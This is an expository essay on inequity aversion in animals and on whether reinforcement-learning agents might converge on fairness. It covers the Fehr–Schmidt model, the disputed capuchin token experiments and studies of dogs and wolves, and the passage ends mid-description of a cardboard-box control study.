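# Animal inequity aversion and the emergence of fairness in learning agents

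## Inequity aversion, shared ancestry and convergence

Inequity aversion is a negative response to an unequal division of rewards, and it depends on comparing one's own reward with another's. Economists developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why people in experiments turn down money. Biologists took it up after *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003) described capuchin monkeys that balked at trading a token for cucumber when a neighbour got a grape. Researchers have since looked for the same response in apes, dogs, rats, crows and parrots, and they still disagree about what the results show.

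Animals that are only distantly related may share a dislike of unequal rewards. Whether we should expect learning machines to dislike them too depends on why the animals do. If the response is a quirk that monkeys and humans inherited from a common ancestor, it would be no guide to how a computer program will behave. It might be a fairly good guide if it evolves independently wherever individuals have to cooperate. A precise definition of the response helps to distinguish these explanations, and economics provides one.

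### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Most economic models assume that people care only about their own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), kept the assumption that people choose rationally and changed what they want. A person in their model gains satisfaction, or utility, from money and loses some of it whenever the payoffs are unequal. For two people, where x is one's own payoff and y is the other's:

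U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

When the other person has more, utility falls by alpha (α) times the gap, so alpha measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, the aversion to getting less than another. When the other person has less, utility falls by beta (β) times the gap, so beta measures advantageous inequity aversion, the aversion to getting more. In a larger group, the person compares themselves with each of the others and averages the penalties.

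A person with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.3 who is dividing ten dollars with someone else values an even split at 5. Getting 2 while the other gets 8 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so this person would rather both got nothing. Getting 8 while the other gets 2 is worth 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2, which is still more than 5, so the person keeps the larger share. Only someone with a beta above 0.5 would give money away unprompted, because each dollar given away costs them one dollar and narrows the gap by two.

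Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is never larger than alpha (falling behind hurts at least as much as being ahead) and that it lies between 0 and 1. At a beta of 1, people would throw away a dollar to shrink their own lead, which they considered implausible. They put no ceiling on alpha. They took the other players in the experiment as the reference group and an equal split as the reference point. This is reasonable for strangers who enter a laboratory as equals, but much less obviously so for a monkey facing both a cage-mate and a human with a bowl of grapes.

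In real people, alpha averages 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and beta averages 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396), according to *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the field, reports 0.533 and 0.326 from a version of the same analysis with slightly more estimates. So the average person dislikes both kinds of inequality, and the invented person above is not far from average.

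The estimates behind these averages vary widely. About 40% of the alpha estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected are zero or negative, and in the studies that measured both parameters, alpha exceeds beta only about 40% of the time, contrary to the original assumption. The raw average for alpha is 0.63 in games where another player's choices affect the result, but 0.12 in tasks where people choose between divisions on their own. Nunnari and Pozzi think that alpha in the games reflects a wish to reciprocate as well as a dislike of inequality. Fehr and Charness review tests that classify people by their choices between equal and unequal divisions. In these tests, 7 to 12% of students count as inequality-averse, compared with 23 to 68% of people in samples of the broader population.

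### The ultimatum game and the impunity game

Much of the human evidence comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but responders often refuse low ones, and proposers seem to know this. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 71% of offers gave the responder 40 to 50% of the money, and under 4% gave less than 20%.

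The model gives a cut-off share below which the responder refuses an offer. Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be s, where s is less than a half. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), since the proposer gets 1 − 2s more than the responder. Refusing is worth 0, because both players then get nothing and there is no gap. Setting the two equal gives a cut-off of s = α/(1 + 2α). If α is 0.5, the responder refuses anything below a quarter of the money. The cut-off stays below one half however large α becomes.

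The impunity game differs from the ultimatum game only in that the proposer keeps the proposed share even if the responder refuses. Refusing therefore makes the inequality worse. When offered 2 dollars out of 10, a responder with an alpha of 0.5 still gets a utility of −1 from accepting, but refusing leaves them with 0 against the proposer's 8, for a utility of −4. Accepting is better for every alpha of zero or more, so someone with Fehr–Schmidt preferences never refuses in the impunity game.

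Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40% of responders still turned down unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal, so refusing was not a way of sending a message. They argue that anger or disgust commits people to a course of behaviour even when it is against their immediate interest, and that over time this earns them a reputation for not tolerating bad treatment.

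*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports a much lower figure. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split in their own favour without knowing which game they were in, so responders had no reason to expect worse treatment in one game than in the other. Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. This looks like the cleaner comparison, since real people made all the offers, whereas Yamagishi and colleagues relied partly on offers fixed in advance. In both studies, responders refuse far less often when refusing can't reduce the proposer's payoff, but a dislike of inequality cannot explain the refusals that remain.

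This matters for the animals because most of those tested have played something like the impunity game. In the usual accept/reject task, an animal sees what its partner gets and can then take or refuse its own reward, often by trading a token for it. Refusing doesn't affect the partner's food. As Fletcher (2008) pointed out about the capuchins, a monkey that turns down cucumber while its neighbour goes on eating grapes has increased the inequity. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) includes a table of 38 animal studies, of which 18 used impunity tasks and two more combined an impunity task with a choice between divisions.

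An animal's refusal is therefore not the behaviour that the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts, even though researchers call both inequity aversion. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) reply in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* that, outside the laboratory, an animal that protests may get a larger share next time or may leave for a better partner. They argue that a refusal that loses food today could therefore still benefit the animal over its lifetime. This is a plausible account of why such a reaction might have evolved, but it does not establish that the animal is reacting to its partner's reward. The animal could instead be reacting to seeing a grape and not getting it.

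### Reinforcement learners and social dilemmas

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward that its designer has chosen. Suppose the program controls a figure in a simple video game and receives one point for each apple it picks up. At first it moves at random. Whenever a series of moves leads to an apple, an update rule makes those moves a little more likely in similar situations, and after enough repetitions the figure heads straight for the apples. The program's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions based on what it observes.

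In the simplest set-up, the learner is rewarded only for its own payoff, so alpha and beta in the formula are both zero. Designers can also write the two penalties into the reward, as some began to do in 2018, but then they have built in the dislike of inequality. The more interesting case for convergence is a learner that starts with both values at zero and has to deal with others.

Its difficulties there have a standard form. In a social dilemma each individual gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose:

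| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). B faces the same payoffs, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Two simple learners that each maximise their own reward usually reach the same outcome. Much of the research on machines uses sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps in a simulated world, so cooperating is a learned course of behaviour rather than a single move.

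When the inequity penalties are added to the table, only beta, the penalty for being ahead, can encourage cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 5β, because the defector is five points ahead, and that falls below the 3 from mutual cooperation only when beta is above 0.4. The pooled human average of 0.331 is too low, at least with these payoffs. Alpha, the penalty for being behind, makes cooperating with a defector even worse, 0 − 5α instead of 0, so a player who expects the other to defect has more reason to defect first.

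Alpha, the dislike of getting less than others, supports cooperation once players can punish each other. Players with a high alpha will give up some of their own payoff to reduce a free rider's, and Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions a few such players can make it worthwhile for a selfish majority to contribute. In a social dilemma without punishment, the dislike of getting more than others is what motivates cooperation. This distinction is easy to miss when applying animal findings to machines, because most of the animal evidence concerns getting less than a partner.

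### Four things that "fairness" can mean

Two players who both defect get 1 each. The result is perfectly equal, and hardly anyone would offer it as an example of a sense of fairness. People use the word for at least four different things, which form a rough ladder, each rung asking for more evidence than the one below:

1. An equal outcome. The parties end up with the same amount, for whatever reason, including luck or the rules of the game.
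2. A learned policy that produces equal outcomes. An individual has learned to take turns or share because doing so pays, and would stop if it ceased to pay.
3. A preference based on comparison. The individual minds the difference between its own reward and another's, and will give something up because of it. This is inequity aversion proper.
4. An enforced norm. Members of a group share a standard for dividing things, apply it to everyone and act against those who break it.

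The fairness of an outcome is poor evidence of whether the people involved care about fairness. A purely selfish proposer in the ultimatum game will offer close to half if low offers tend to be refused. People who do care about fairness can also accept very unequal outcomes. Fehr and Charness describe two responders who would each refuse anything under 40% if they were alone with the proposer. When they compete, and only one of them has to accept for the deal to go through, both accept an offer of 3% because each expects the other to accept and so can't prevent the inequality by refusing.

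To place an animal or a program on the third rung, an experimenter has to change what the partner gets while holding everything else constant, including what food is in view. The fourth rung requires more. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, separate inequity aversion from judgements about how people ought to divide things and from the willingness to enforce those judgements. Humans do enforce them. In experiments that Fehr and Charness review, bystanders pay their own money to punish someone who treated a stranger unfairly. Brosnan and de Waal reserve the full human sense of fairness for standards that apply to the whole community, which they suspect require language. A monkey that throws back its own cucumber is on the third rung at most.

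### Conserved and convergent traits

Biologists distinguish two main explanations for a trait that several species share. One is that the trait is conserved, meaning that the species inherited it from a common ancestor. For example, a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper all have one bone in the upper part, two in the lower part and then a cluster of small bones leading to the digits. These animals inherited that arrangement from an early four-limbed ancestor, and neither flying nor swimming requires it.

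A convergent trait is one that evolved separately in several lineages under similar pressures. Sharks are fish, and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land, yet both have smooth, tapering bodies with fins. The ancestors of dolphins lost the shape of a fish, and their descendants evolved a similar shape again because it reduces drag when swimming fast.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about machines. If inequity aversion is conserved, its presence in monkeys and humans gives no reason to expect it in a reinforcement learner, which shares no ancestor with either. (A program that learns from human writing could pick it up by imitation, but that could happen under either explanation.) If inequity aversion is convergent, a machine under the same pressure might well develop it, just as submarines and dolphins are both streamlined because that reduces drag in water.

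Things that converge on the same form can still work differently. A submarine is shaped like a dolphin but has a propeller instead of a tail. Similarly, learners under pressure to cooperate could converge on equal outcomes, or on policies of sharing, without any preference based on comparison. The learners must also face that pressure. On the cooperation hypothesis, inequity aversion evolves in species whose members regularly cooperate with non-relatives, where an individual that keeps getting the worse of a partnership can look for another one. A program trained alone, or permanently paired with one partner, faces no such pressure. Shared ancestry also limits the comparison with machines. Sharks and dolphins evolved their similar shapes separately, but both are vertebrates with the same basic kinds of muscle and nerve. Convergence between two mammals, or even between a mammal and a bird,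 is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than it would be if the animals had less in common.

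## Capuchins: the 2003 experiment and the dispute over its controls

Capuchins are small South American monkeys that share food readily and cooperate with unrelated members of their group. In about 1999 Sarah Brosnan, a graduate student at Emory University in Atlanta, was feeding peanuts to some of them while trying to stop the dominant male from taking them all. He went indoors, came back with a piece of monkey chow and pushed it through the fence at her. She gave him nothing for it, so he tried an orange peel and then a quarter of an orange, and she finally gave him a peanut. She told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Brosnan and de Waal 2003*, that she was fairly sure he would have taken the orange if she had offered him a choice between it and the peanut. Perhaps he wanted the peanut because the other monkeys were getting them.

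### The 2003 experiment

Brosnan and her supervisor, Frans de Waal, tested the idea by putting two monkeys side by side, with mesh between them, and trading with each in turn. Brosnan gave a monkey a small granite stone and held out her open hand. If the monkey put the stone in her palm within 60 seconds, she gave it a piece of food from a transparent bowl. The food was either a grape or a quarter of a cucumber slice. All the monkeys would trade for cucumber when nothing better was available, but given a choice they took the grape at least 90% of the time.

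Ten monkeys began the study. In preliminary tests the males traded just as readily whatever their partner got, so the main results in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* concern only five females. (Brosnan told Sridhar that later work found no difference between the sexes, and she suspects that this one was an accident of small samples.) Each female went through four conditions twice, on different days, with 25 trades per session. She always got cucumber. What changed was what she saw just before her turn:

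| Condition | What the subject saw | Trades she completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Partner traded a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequity | Partner traded a token for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner got a grape without trading | 20% |
| Food control | A grape went into the partner's empty compartment | 55% |

Emory's own account of the research, *Yerkes study* (Duncan, 2003), reports that the monkeys refused about 5% of trades in the equity condition, 40% in the inequity condition and 80% when the partner got a grape without trading. In a little under half of the refusals, the monkey failed to hand back the stone. In the rest, she traded but then wouldn't take or eat the cucumber. Some monkeys threw the stone or the food out of the chamber, which is odd for animals that had traded reliably for two years and normally ate cucumber.

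Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins compare their rewards with what is available and their efforts with those of others, and that inequity aversion therefore has an early evolutionary origin. They wrote that social emotions like those of humans might motivate the monkeys, but that the data couldn't settle the question.

### The grape in the empty compartment

The food control matters because the equity and inequity conditions differ in two ways. In the inequity condition, the partner got a grape and the monkeys could see grapes, whereas in the equity condition they could see only cucumber. A monkey that wanted a grape, regardless of who else had one, would also refuse more often in the inequity condition. The food control kept the grapes in view but removed the partner. If the monkeys were reacting to a partner's better reward, refusals should have dropped back towards 5%, but they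 were 45%, slightly above the rate with a partner present.

The psychologist Clive Wynne made this objection in 2004. He gave refusal rates of 43% in the inequity condition and 49% in the food control, figures that Fletcher (2008) repeats in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*. No other monkey was present in the food control, so unequal treatment could not explain the refusals there, and the sight of a grape seemed to be enough.

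*Brosnan and de Waal reply* argues that the averages hide changes within a session. Refusals fell over time in the food control, as though the monkeys were getting used to the situation, and rose when a partner was eating the grapes. Brosnan and de Waal had originally compared the first 15 trades with the last 10, but with five animals their test can't give a p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance) below 2/32, or about 0.06. For the reply, they fitted a line to the refusals in each condition and found that the slopes differed, with a p-value below 0.001.

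The evidence is weaker than the tiny p-value implies. The published statistics fit an analysis of 75 data points, one for each of 25 trials in three conditions, so the p-value seems to come from counting trials rather than monkeys. Refusals also rose gradually in the equity condition, where neither monkey got a grape. The food control was the only condition in which refusals fell and the only one in which the monkey was alone, so the difference could be due to the presence of another monkey rather than unequal rewards.

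Being alone could also have distorted the control in the other direction. Capuchins are social animals, and Brosnan acknowledged to Sridhar that isolation may have influenced their reactions. The grapes piled up in the empty compartment, so by the end of a session the monkey was sitting next to 25 of them. The isolation and the pile of grapes might each have made her more likely to refuse than just seeing a grape would. The original food control therefore can't show whether the partner mattered.

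The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raised a different problem in 2004. A monkey that refuses the lesser reward only widens the gap, as in the impunity game. Brosnan and de Waal replied that their monkeys could not change the division. The researchers were looking for precursors of the human response and listed three: noticing that rewards differ, reacting when another individual gets more, and making a sacrifice to alter what the other gets. Their experiment mainly concerned the second. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the experiment showed a good deal less than readers had thought.

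### Expectation, frustration and food out of reach

Capuchins became one of the best-studied species in this field. Schweinfurth and Call, in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, found 17 studies of them. In much of the early work, researchers tried to explain the refusals without appealing to comparisons between individuals.

Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed in 2006 that an animal turns down poor food when it expects to get the better food it can see. They tested all the great ape species, giving them food without requiring any work. As Fletcher describes the results, apes ignored fewer pieces of the poorer food when another ape was getting the better kind, and they begged more. Inequity aversion predicts the opposite. The begging suggests that the apes thought they might get the better food too.

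Brosnan and de Waal had already considered expectation in 2003. A monkey that has received cucumber for trade after trade has no reason from her own experience to expect a grape, they argued, so any such expectation must come from seeing grapes, and perhaps from seeing a partner eat them. Oberliessen and Kalenscher point out that if a partner's grape raises a monkey's hopes, the explanation is no longer purely non-social, because the monkey has to attend to what the partner gets. But it still isn't inequity aversion. A monkey with raised hopes wants a grape for herself and needn't mind that her partner has one. (In a later variant, social disappointment, the animal blames the human who could have given it something better.)

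Peter Roma and colleagues suggested in 2006 that the monkeys were reacting to a drop in the quality of their own reward. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) describes this effect, called successive negative contrast, as a drop in working or eating after a reward unexpectedly gets worse. Brosnan and de Waal's monkeys took turns as subject and partner, so some had eaten grapes in the experiment before they were offered cucumber.

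Roma's group tested eight females in pairs. One monkey in each pair (the model) got grapes in some phases and cucumber in others, while the other (the witness) always got cucumber. Witnesses refused cucumber no more often when the model was eating grapes than when it was eating cucumber. Models switched to cucumber after getting used to grapes refused it more often than witnesses did. This pattern fits frustration at a downgrade and shows no sign of inequity aversion.

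Brosnan and de Waal (2006), in *Partial Support From a Nonreplication*, objected that Roma's monkeys hadn't worked for their food. They also objected that Roma's group had compared refusals of food with Brosnan and de Waal's combined count of refused food and unreturned tokens. Counting only refused food, Brosnan and de Waal's monkeys had refused 25% of the time in the inequity condition, not 45%, and Roma's witnesses had refused about 15%. Brosnan and de Waal took this 15% as partial support for their view. That is a mistake, because a refusal rate is evidence of a response to inequity only if it is higher than the rate when both monkeys get cucumber, and in Roma's experiment it wasn't.

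Their other argument was better. Three of the five females in the 2003 experiment had watched a partner receive grapes before getting any themselves. They refused about as often as the two that had already had grapes, and no more often in their second session, after their own turn with the grapes. Brosnan and de Waal admitted that statistics would be meaningless with groups of three and two. Still, if monkeys that had not yet experienced a downgrade refused about as often, a downgrade can't be the whole explanation.

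The remaining possible explanation was the sight of preferred food that the monkey couldn't have. In *Are capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) inequity averse?*, Dubreuil, Gentile and Visalberghi (2006) tested six capuchins in Rome, again without a task. They attributed refusals of the poorer food to frustration at seeing the preferred food but not getting it. When a partner received and ate the preferred food, the subject behaved much as in the control condition, and monkeys were more willing to accept the poorer food.

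Animals often eat more when others are eating, an effect called social facilitation. Fletcher thinks this would explain the higher acceptance in both the Rome experiment and the ape study. If so, a partner's eating could raise acceptance while a dislike of inequity lowered it, and the experimenter would see only the net result. Inequity aversion therefore remains possible in these experiments, but social facilitation is not evidence for it.

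Alan Silberberg, who had worked on Roma's study, then joined the Rome researchers for a test that did use tokens. Silberberg, Crescimbene and colleagues (2009), in *Does inequity aversion depend on a frustration effect?*, tested 11 females. The witnesses traded as often and as quickly whatever the model received, so they showed no inequity aversion. But the models were also unaffected by the food they had received earlier, so there was no frustration effect either. Silberberg and colleagues concluded that apparent inequity effects depend on procedures that induce frustration, and that frustration in primates comes and goes. This explanation is hard to test because it fits both the presence and the absence of refusals. Neither the original finding nor the leading alternative to it had replicated in a larger group of females doing a similar task.

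### Monkeys that work for their food

The defenders' main experimental reply came in 2007, when van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal tested 13 monkeys, four of them male, with the token task. They kept the better food in view even when both monkeys were trading for the poorer kind, which removed the flaw in the original equity condition. The monkeys still responded to a partner's better reward. According to Fletcher, they performed worst when they had to put in a large effort and could see their partner being better paid. (Oberliessen and Kalenscher write that the better food was also in view in the equity condition of 2003, but the original paper and Brosnan's interview both contradict this.)

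According to National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals*, de Waal noted that capuchins dislike getting less than their peers but don't react to getting more. In terms of the Fehr–Schmidt model, the experiment gave some support for an alpha above zero but none for a beta above zero.

The defenders could also answer Roma and Dubreuil by pointing to effort. Animals in the wild constantly come across food in unequal amounts, so they may have no reason to object when a neighbour happens to find more, but they might object to getting less for the same work. The evidence fits this fairly well. Schweinfurth and Call review five sets of results from free-food tests, including one from de Waal's own laboratory, and none showed inequity aversion.

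But when there is a task, the monkey can refuse to do it as well as refuse the food. Nearly half of the refusals in 2003 were failures to return the stone, which can't happen when the food is free. A monkey that has lost interest for any reason may stop working long before she turns down food that is already in front of her. So requiring effort makes refusals easier to detect but doesn't show what causes them. It also can't explain why some token tests found no response to inequity. Fontenot, Watson and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Food Preferences on Token Exchange and Behavioural Responses to Inequality*, tested five females and found no indication that they took account of a partner's effort or reward.

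*The influence of reward quality and quantity and spatial proximity* (Talbot, Parrish and colleagues, 2017) reports the most careful token experiment on the defenders' side. The researchers tested 13 capuchins at two laboratories, with containers of both foods always in view. They replaced the old food control with a contrast condition, in which the experimenter held up the better food before each trade but then gave both monkeys the poorer food. As in the inequity condition, the subject had a partner and saw the better food, but now the partner didn't receive it.

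Refusals rose in the inequity condition but not in the contrast condition. When the two foods were a favourite and a least favourite, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled, from about 10% of trades under equity to about 19% under inequity for a typical monkey. This effect is far smaller than the 2003 increase from 5% to 40%, but the comparison is much better controlled and gives good evidence that the partner's reward makes a difference. However, a grape that another monkey receives may raise the subject's hopes more than a grape that the experimenter shows and puts back. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to deliver the grape to an empty compartment while a companion sat nearby with nothing better than the subject had.

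Other results from the same experiment fit less easily with inequity aversion. The monkeys objected only when they got the food they liked least. If they got the middling food while a partner got the best, they kept trading. Talbot and colleagues infer that refusals result from the low value of the monkey's own food rather than the size of the gap, probably because a monkey loses little by throwing away a bad reward. The Fehr–Schmidt penalty, by contrast, grows with the gap. The monkeys also didn't object to getting one piece of cereal when a partner got three or five. They took about a third of a second longer to trade in both the inequity and the contrast conditions, so seeing better food seems to have made them hesitate whether or not a partner got it.

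The token task had been in use for 17 years when *Negative Behavioral Contrast in Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus sp.)* was published in 2020. The paper again proposes that the monkeys' behavior could reflect the contrast between the foods rather than a precursor of justice.

### Letting the monkey choose the division

In a choice task, unlike a token trade, the monkey decides how much each animal gets. Fletcher let male capuchins choose between two drawers. Both gave one piece of food to the monkey that pulled them, but the first gave the partner opposite one piece and the second gave the partner three. The food was always the same kind, so a drop in quality could not cause frustration.

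In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the equal drawer is worth 1 and the unequal one is worth 1 − 2α, so any monkey with α above zero should choose the equal drawer. The seven males in the choosing role chose it more often than chance, but they chose at random when no partner was there to collect the extra food. Six of the seven shifted in the expected direction, although the result was statistically significant for only one of them.

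This result is closer to what economists mean by inequity aversion than anything in the token experiments. But the monkeys gave up nothing by choosing the equal drawer, so the result doesn't show that a capuchin would make a sacrifice for equality. They may also have chosen it because they prefer their rivals to eat less, not because they care about equality. A monkey with that preference would also have chosen a division that left its partner with nothing, if Fletcher had offered one.

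Schweinfurth and Call describe a 2010 experiment in which Ayaka Takimoto and colleagues did offer six capuchins that option. The monkeys preferred an equal division to one that favoured themselves when their partner was subordinate, but were indifferent when the partner was dominant. When an opaque screen hid the partner, they no longer preferred equality with subordinates, and with dominants they chose the division that favoured themselves. They even chose to get less than a subordinate rather than more. Neither simple spite nor a general liking for equal shares can explain these choices, which depended on who was watching. In 2011, Takimoto and Kazuo Fujita found the preference for equality with subordinates again, but only when both animals had helped to obtain the food.

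Capuchins can also cooperate despite unequal rewards. Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal (2006), in *Partner's Behavior, Not Reward Distribution, Determines Success in an Unequal Cooperative Task*, had pairs of capuchins pull a bar together to bring food within reach. They succeeded about as often whether the two rewards were equal or not. Pairs in which the monkeys took turns getting the better food did better than pairs in which one monkey kept claiming it. Schweinfurth and Call count this among the positive results, which seems generous, because the monkeys tolerated an unequal reward on any one pull, and a monkey whose partner takes the best food every time has a selfish reason to stop pulling.

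None of these tasks required the monkey to give up a reward for an equal division. In *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015) designed a task that would, modelled on experiments in which people, including young children, sacrifice their own reward to avoid an unequal division. Eight capuchins sat opposite a partner with a rotating tray of food between them, and the researchers tested divisions that favoured the partner and divisions that favoured the subject.

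The monkeys showed no aversion to either. They chose according to the food offered to them, and neither their choices nor their reaction times changed when the situation stopped being social. Eight animals are too few to rule out a weak preference. But this experiment is the closest to the human tests, and the monkeys did not make a sacrifice that children will make to avoid inequality. If capuchins dislike inequality, they appear to act on that dislike only when the food at stake is hardly worth having.

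### Why the laboratories disagree

Schweinfurth and Call sort the results by task. Because some studies included more than one experiment, they count datasets:

| Task | Found inequity aversion | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trading tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Pulling a bar or drawer | 4 | 1 |
| Free food | 0 | 5 |

The results differ just as markedly by laboratory. The two Atlanta centres where Brosnan and de Waal worked reported positive results with tokens, while the laboratory in Rome reported negative results in all three tasks. Seating doesn't explain this difference. De Waal suggested to Schweinfurth and Call that monkeys are more likely to react when sitting side by side than when facing each other, but the monkeys sat face to face in three of the positive drawer experiments.

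The studies had a median of eight monkeys each, so chance could produce a fair amount of this disagreement. Researchers who expect a particular result may also design and score their experiments in ways that favour it. Schweinfurth and Call mention both possibilities but think too many laboratories have found positive results for these to be the explanation. Such a count can't settle the point, because it gives a weak result the same weight as a strong one. Ritov and colleagues later pooled the data instead.

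Schweinfurth and Call asked the researchers how their monkeys lived, and received replies covering 13 of the 17 studies. Familiarity between partners and the size of the social group didn't explain the pattern, but feeding did to some extent. Laboratories tended to find inequity aversion if their monkeys had food available all day, or had several meals and regular snacks. Three laboratories that fed their monkeys at fixed times, with little left over between meals, found none. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that a monkey may object to unequal rewards only if it has enough food to do without the reward it is offered.

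This is plausible, and it agrees with Talbot's finding that monkeys refuse only the food they like least. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from only a handful of laboratories, which differ in much besides mealtimes. One laboratory with positive results fed its monkeys in the evening and tested them first thing in the morning, when they should have been hungry. Schweinfurth and Call reply that these monkeys had probably learned to expect more food straight after the test. That may be true, but it is the kind of explanation people find after seeing the result.

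Feeding also doesn't distinguish inequity aversion from rival explanations. A well-fed monkey can do without the cucumber and throw it away, whether she resents her partner's grape or is merely frustrated at not having one. Schweinfurth and Call propose that the laboratories with negative results repeat their experiments after several days of plentiful food. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had deliberately varied hunger to test its effect on inequity aversion.

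## Dogs and rats: tests beyond the primates

Most pet dogs already do things for people in return for food, whereas capuchins have to learn to trade stones with people. By 2018, according to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, researchers had tested more than 140 dogs for inequity aversion, and the early results looked more consistent than those from monkeys. There are fewer rat experiments, and they use a different task, in which the rat decides how much its partner gets.

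### The paw task

In *The absence of reward induces inequity aversion in dogs* (2009), Range, Horn and colleagues adapted the capuchin experiment for pet dogs. Two dogs from the same household sat side by side while an experimenter knelt in front of them with a bowl of food and asked each in turn for its paw, up to 30 times. Bread was the poorer food and sausage the better one.

| Condition | Subject gets | Partner gets |
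|---|---|---|
| Equity | Bread | Bread |
| Quality inequity | Bread | Sausage |
| Effort control | Bread | Bread, without giving a paw |
| Reward inequity | Nothing | Bread |
| Assessment control | Bread | (no partner) |
| No reward | Nothing | (no partner) |

If a dog didn't respond, the experimenter repeated the command, up to ten times according to Scientific American's *Proto-Fairness?*, before ending the session.

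The dogs worked just as long for bread when their partner got sausage, and they kept working when their partner got bread for doing nothing. These two kinds of inequity matter most in the capuchin debate. The dogs gave up early only when they got nothing at all.

An unrewarded dog has a reason to stop even when it is alone, so the important comparison is between how it behaves alone and how it behaves beside a rewarded partner. The dogs gave up sooner beside a rewarded partner. They also needed more commands and licked their lips, yawned and scratched more, behaviors the researchers counted as signs of stress. Range and colleagues concluded that dogs have a primitive form of disadvantageous inequity aversion.

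The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't predict this result. Suppose that giving a paw takes a small effort, c, and that the partner gets one piece of bread whatever the subject does. The subject's utility is −α − c if it gives the paw and −α if it refuses, so refusing is better by c however much the dog dislikes getting less than its partner. A dog with Fehr–Schmidt preferences would stop at the same point with or without a rewarded partner. As with the capuchins, some further reaction, such as annoyance, has to explain the difference.

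The basic result was replicated at first. In *Inequity Aversion Negatively Affects Tolerance and Contact-Seeking Behaviours towards Partner and Experimenter*, Brucks, Essler and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in 32 new dogs. These dogs gave up even sooner than Range's, possibly because the rewarded partner now got the better food. A later study found no difference between breeds that work closely with people and breeds that work independently, although the cooperation hypothesis might predict a stronger response in the first group.

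Horowitz (2012), in *Fair is Fine, but More is Better*, proposed a simpler explanation for why the dogs stopped. The experimenter always rewarded them on the first trial and then never again, and animals gradually abandon behaviour that no longer brings a reward, a process called extinction. Range's dogs did stop gradually, after giving a paw between 5 and 30 more times. Horowitz accepted that extinction alone couldn't explain why the dogs stopped sooner when a partner was rewarded. But she suggested that seeing another dog get food for giving its paw might make it more obvious to the subject that the experimenter no longer rewarded it for doing the same. This would explain the earlier stopping without assuming that the dogs envied their partners.

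Wolves respond in much the same way. In 2017 Jennifer Essler, Sarah Marshall-Pescini and Range tested nine captive wolves and nine pack-living dogs with a similar upbringing. Each animal had to press a buzzer on command, and both species pressed it fewer times when they went unrewarded beside a rewarded partner than when they went unrewarded alone. Two of the dogs and three of the wolves also stopped when their partner got better food, though all five had pressed the buzzer the full 30 times when the food was equal. One of the researchers suggests in a summary on TheScienceBreaker that living with people may make pet dogs more tolerant of this kind of inequity, but the evidence is limited because only five of the 18 animals responded to it. If the animals really are responding to inequity, the wolves' results make it unlikely that dogs acquired the response through domestication.

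### A cardboard box in the partner's place

The evidence from dogs and wolves depends heavily on the condition in which the animal was alone. On every trial in that condition, the experimenter picked up a piece of food, moved it towards the partner's empty place and put it back in the bowl, to match the movement of food in the other conditions. A dog that sees someone repeatedly pick up food and give it to nobody might well think the food could still be for it. If so, it would go on offering its paw for longer than it otherwise would, and dogs with a rewarded partner would seem to give up early by comparison.

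McGetrick, Peters and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs’ responses in inequity paradigms*. Perceived attainability is how likely the dog thinks it is to get the food. The researchers, who again included Range, tested 20 pet dogs that had never done the paw task. They sometimes replaced the partner with a cardboard box, 60 cm tall, with a hole near the top. The experimenter could push a piece of sausage through the hole on each trial, so the food went somewhere definite, as it did when she fed a dog.

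The experiment had six conditions: the subject was either rewarded or unrewarded, and the partner's place held a dog, a box or nothing. Each dog did two sessions a day with the same kind of partner, always the rewarded session first. This order could have made the dogs expect a reward in the second session, but the effect would have been equal in all three cases. A session ended after 30 trials, or earlier if the dog ignored eleven requests for its paw in a row or ten requests to sit.

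If dogs resent a companion that gets a better reward, they should give up sooner when a dog beside them receives food than when a box does. If perceived attainability explains the earlier results, they should give up about equally soon in both cases, and later when the experimenter waves food at an empty space.

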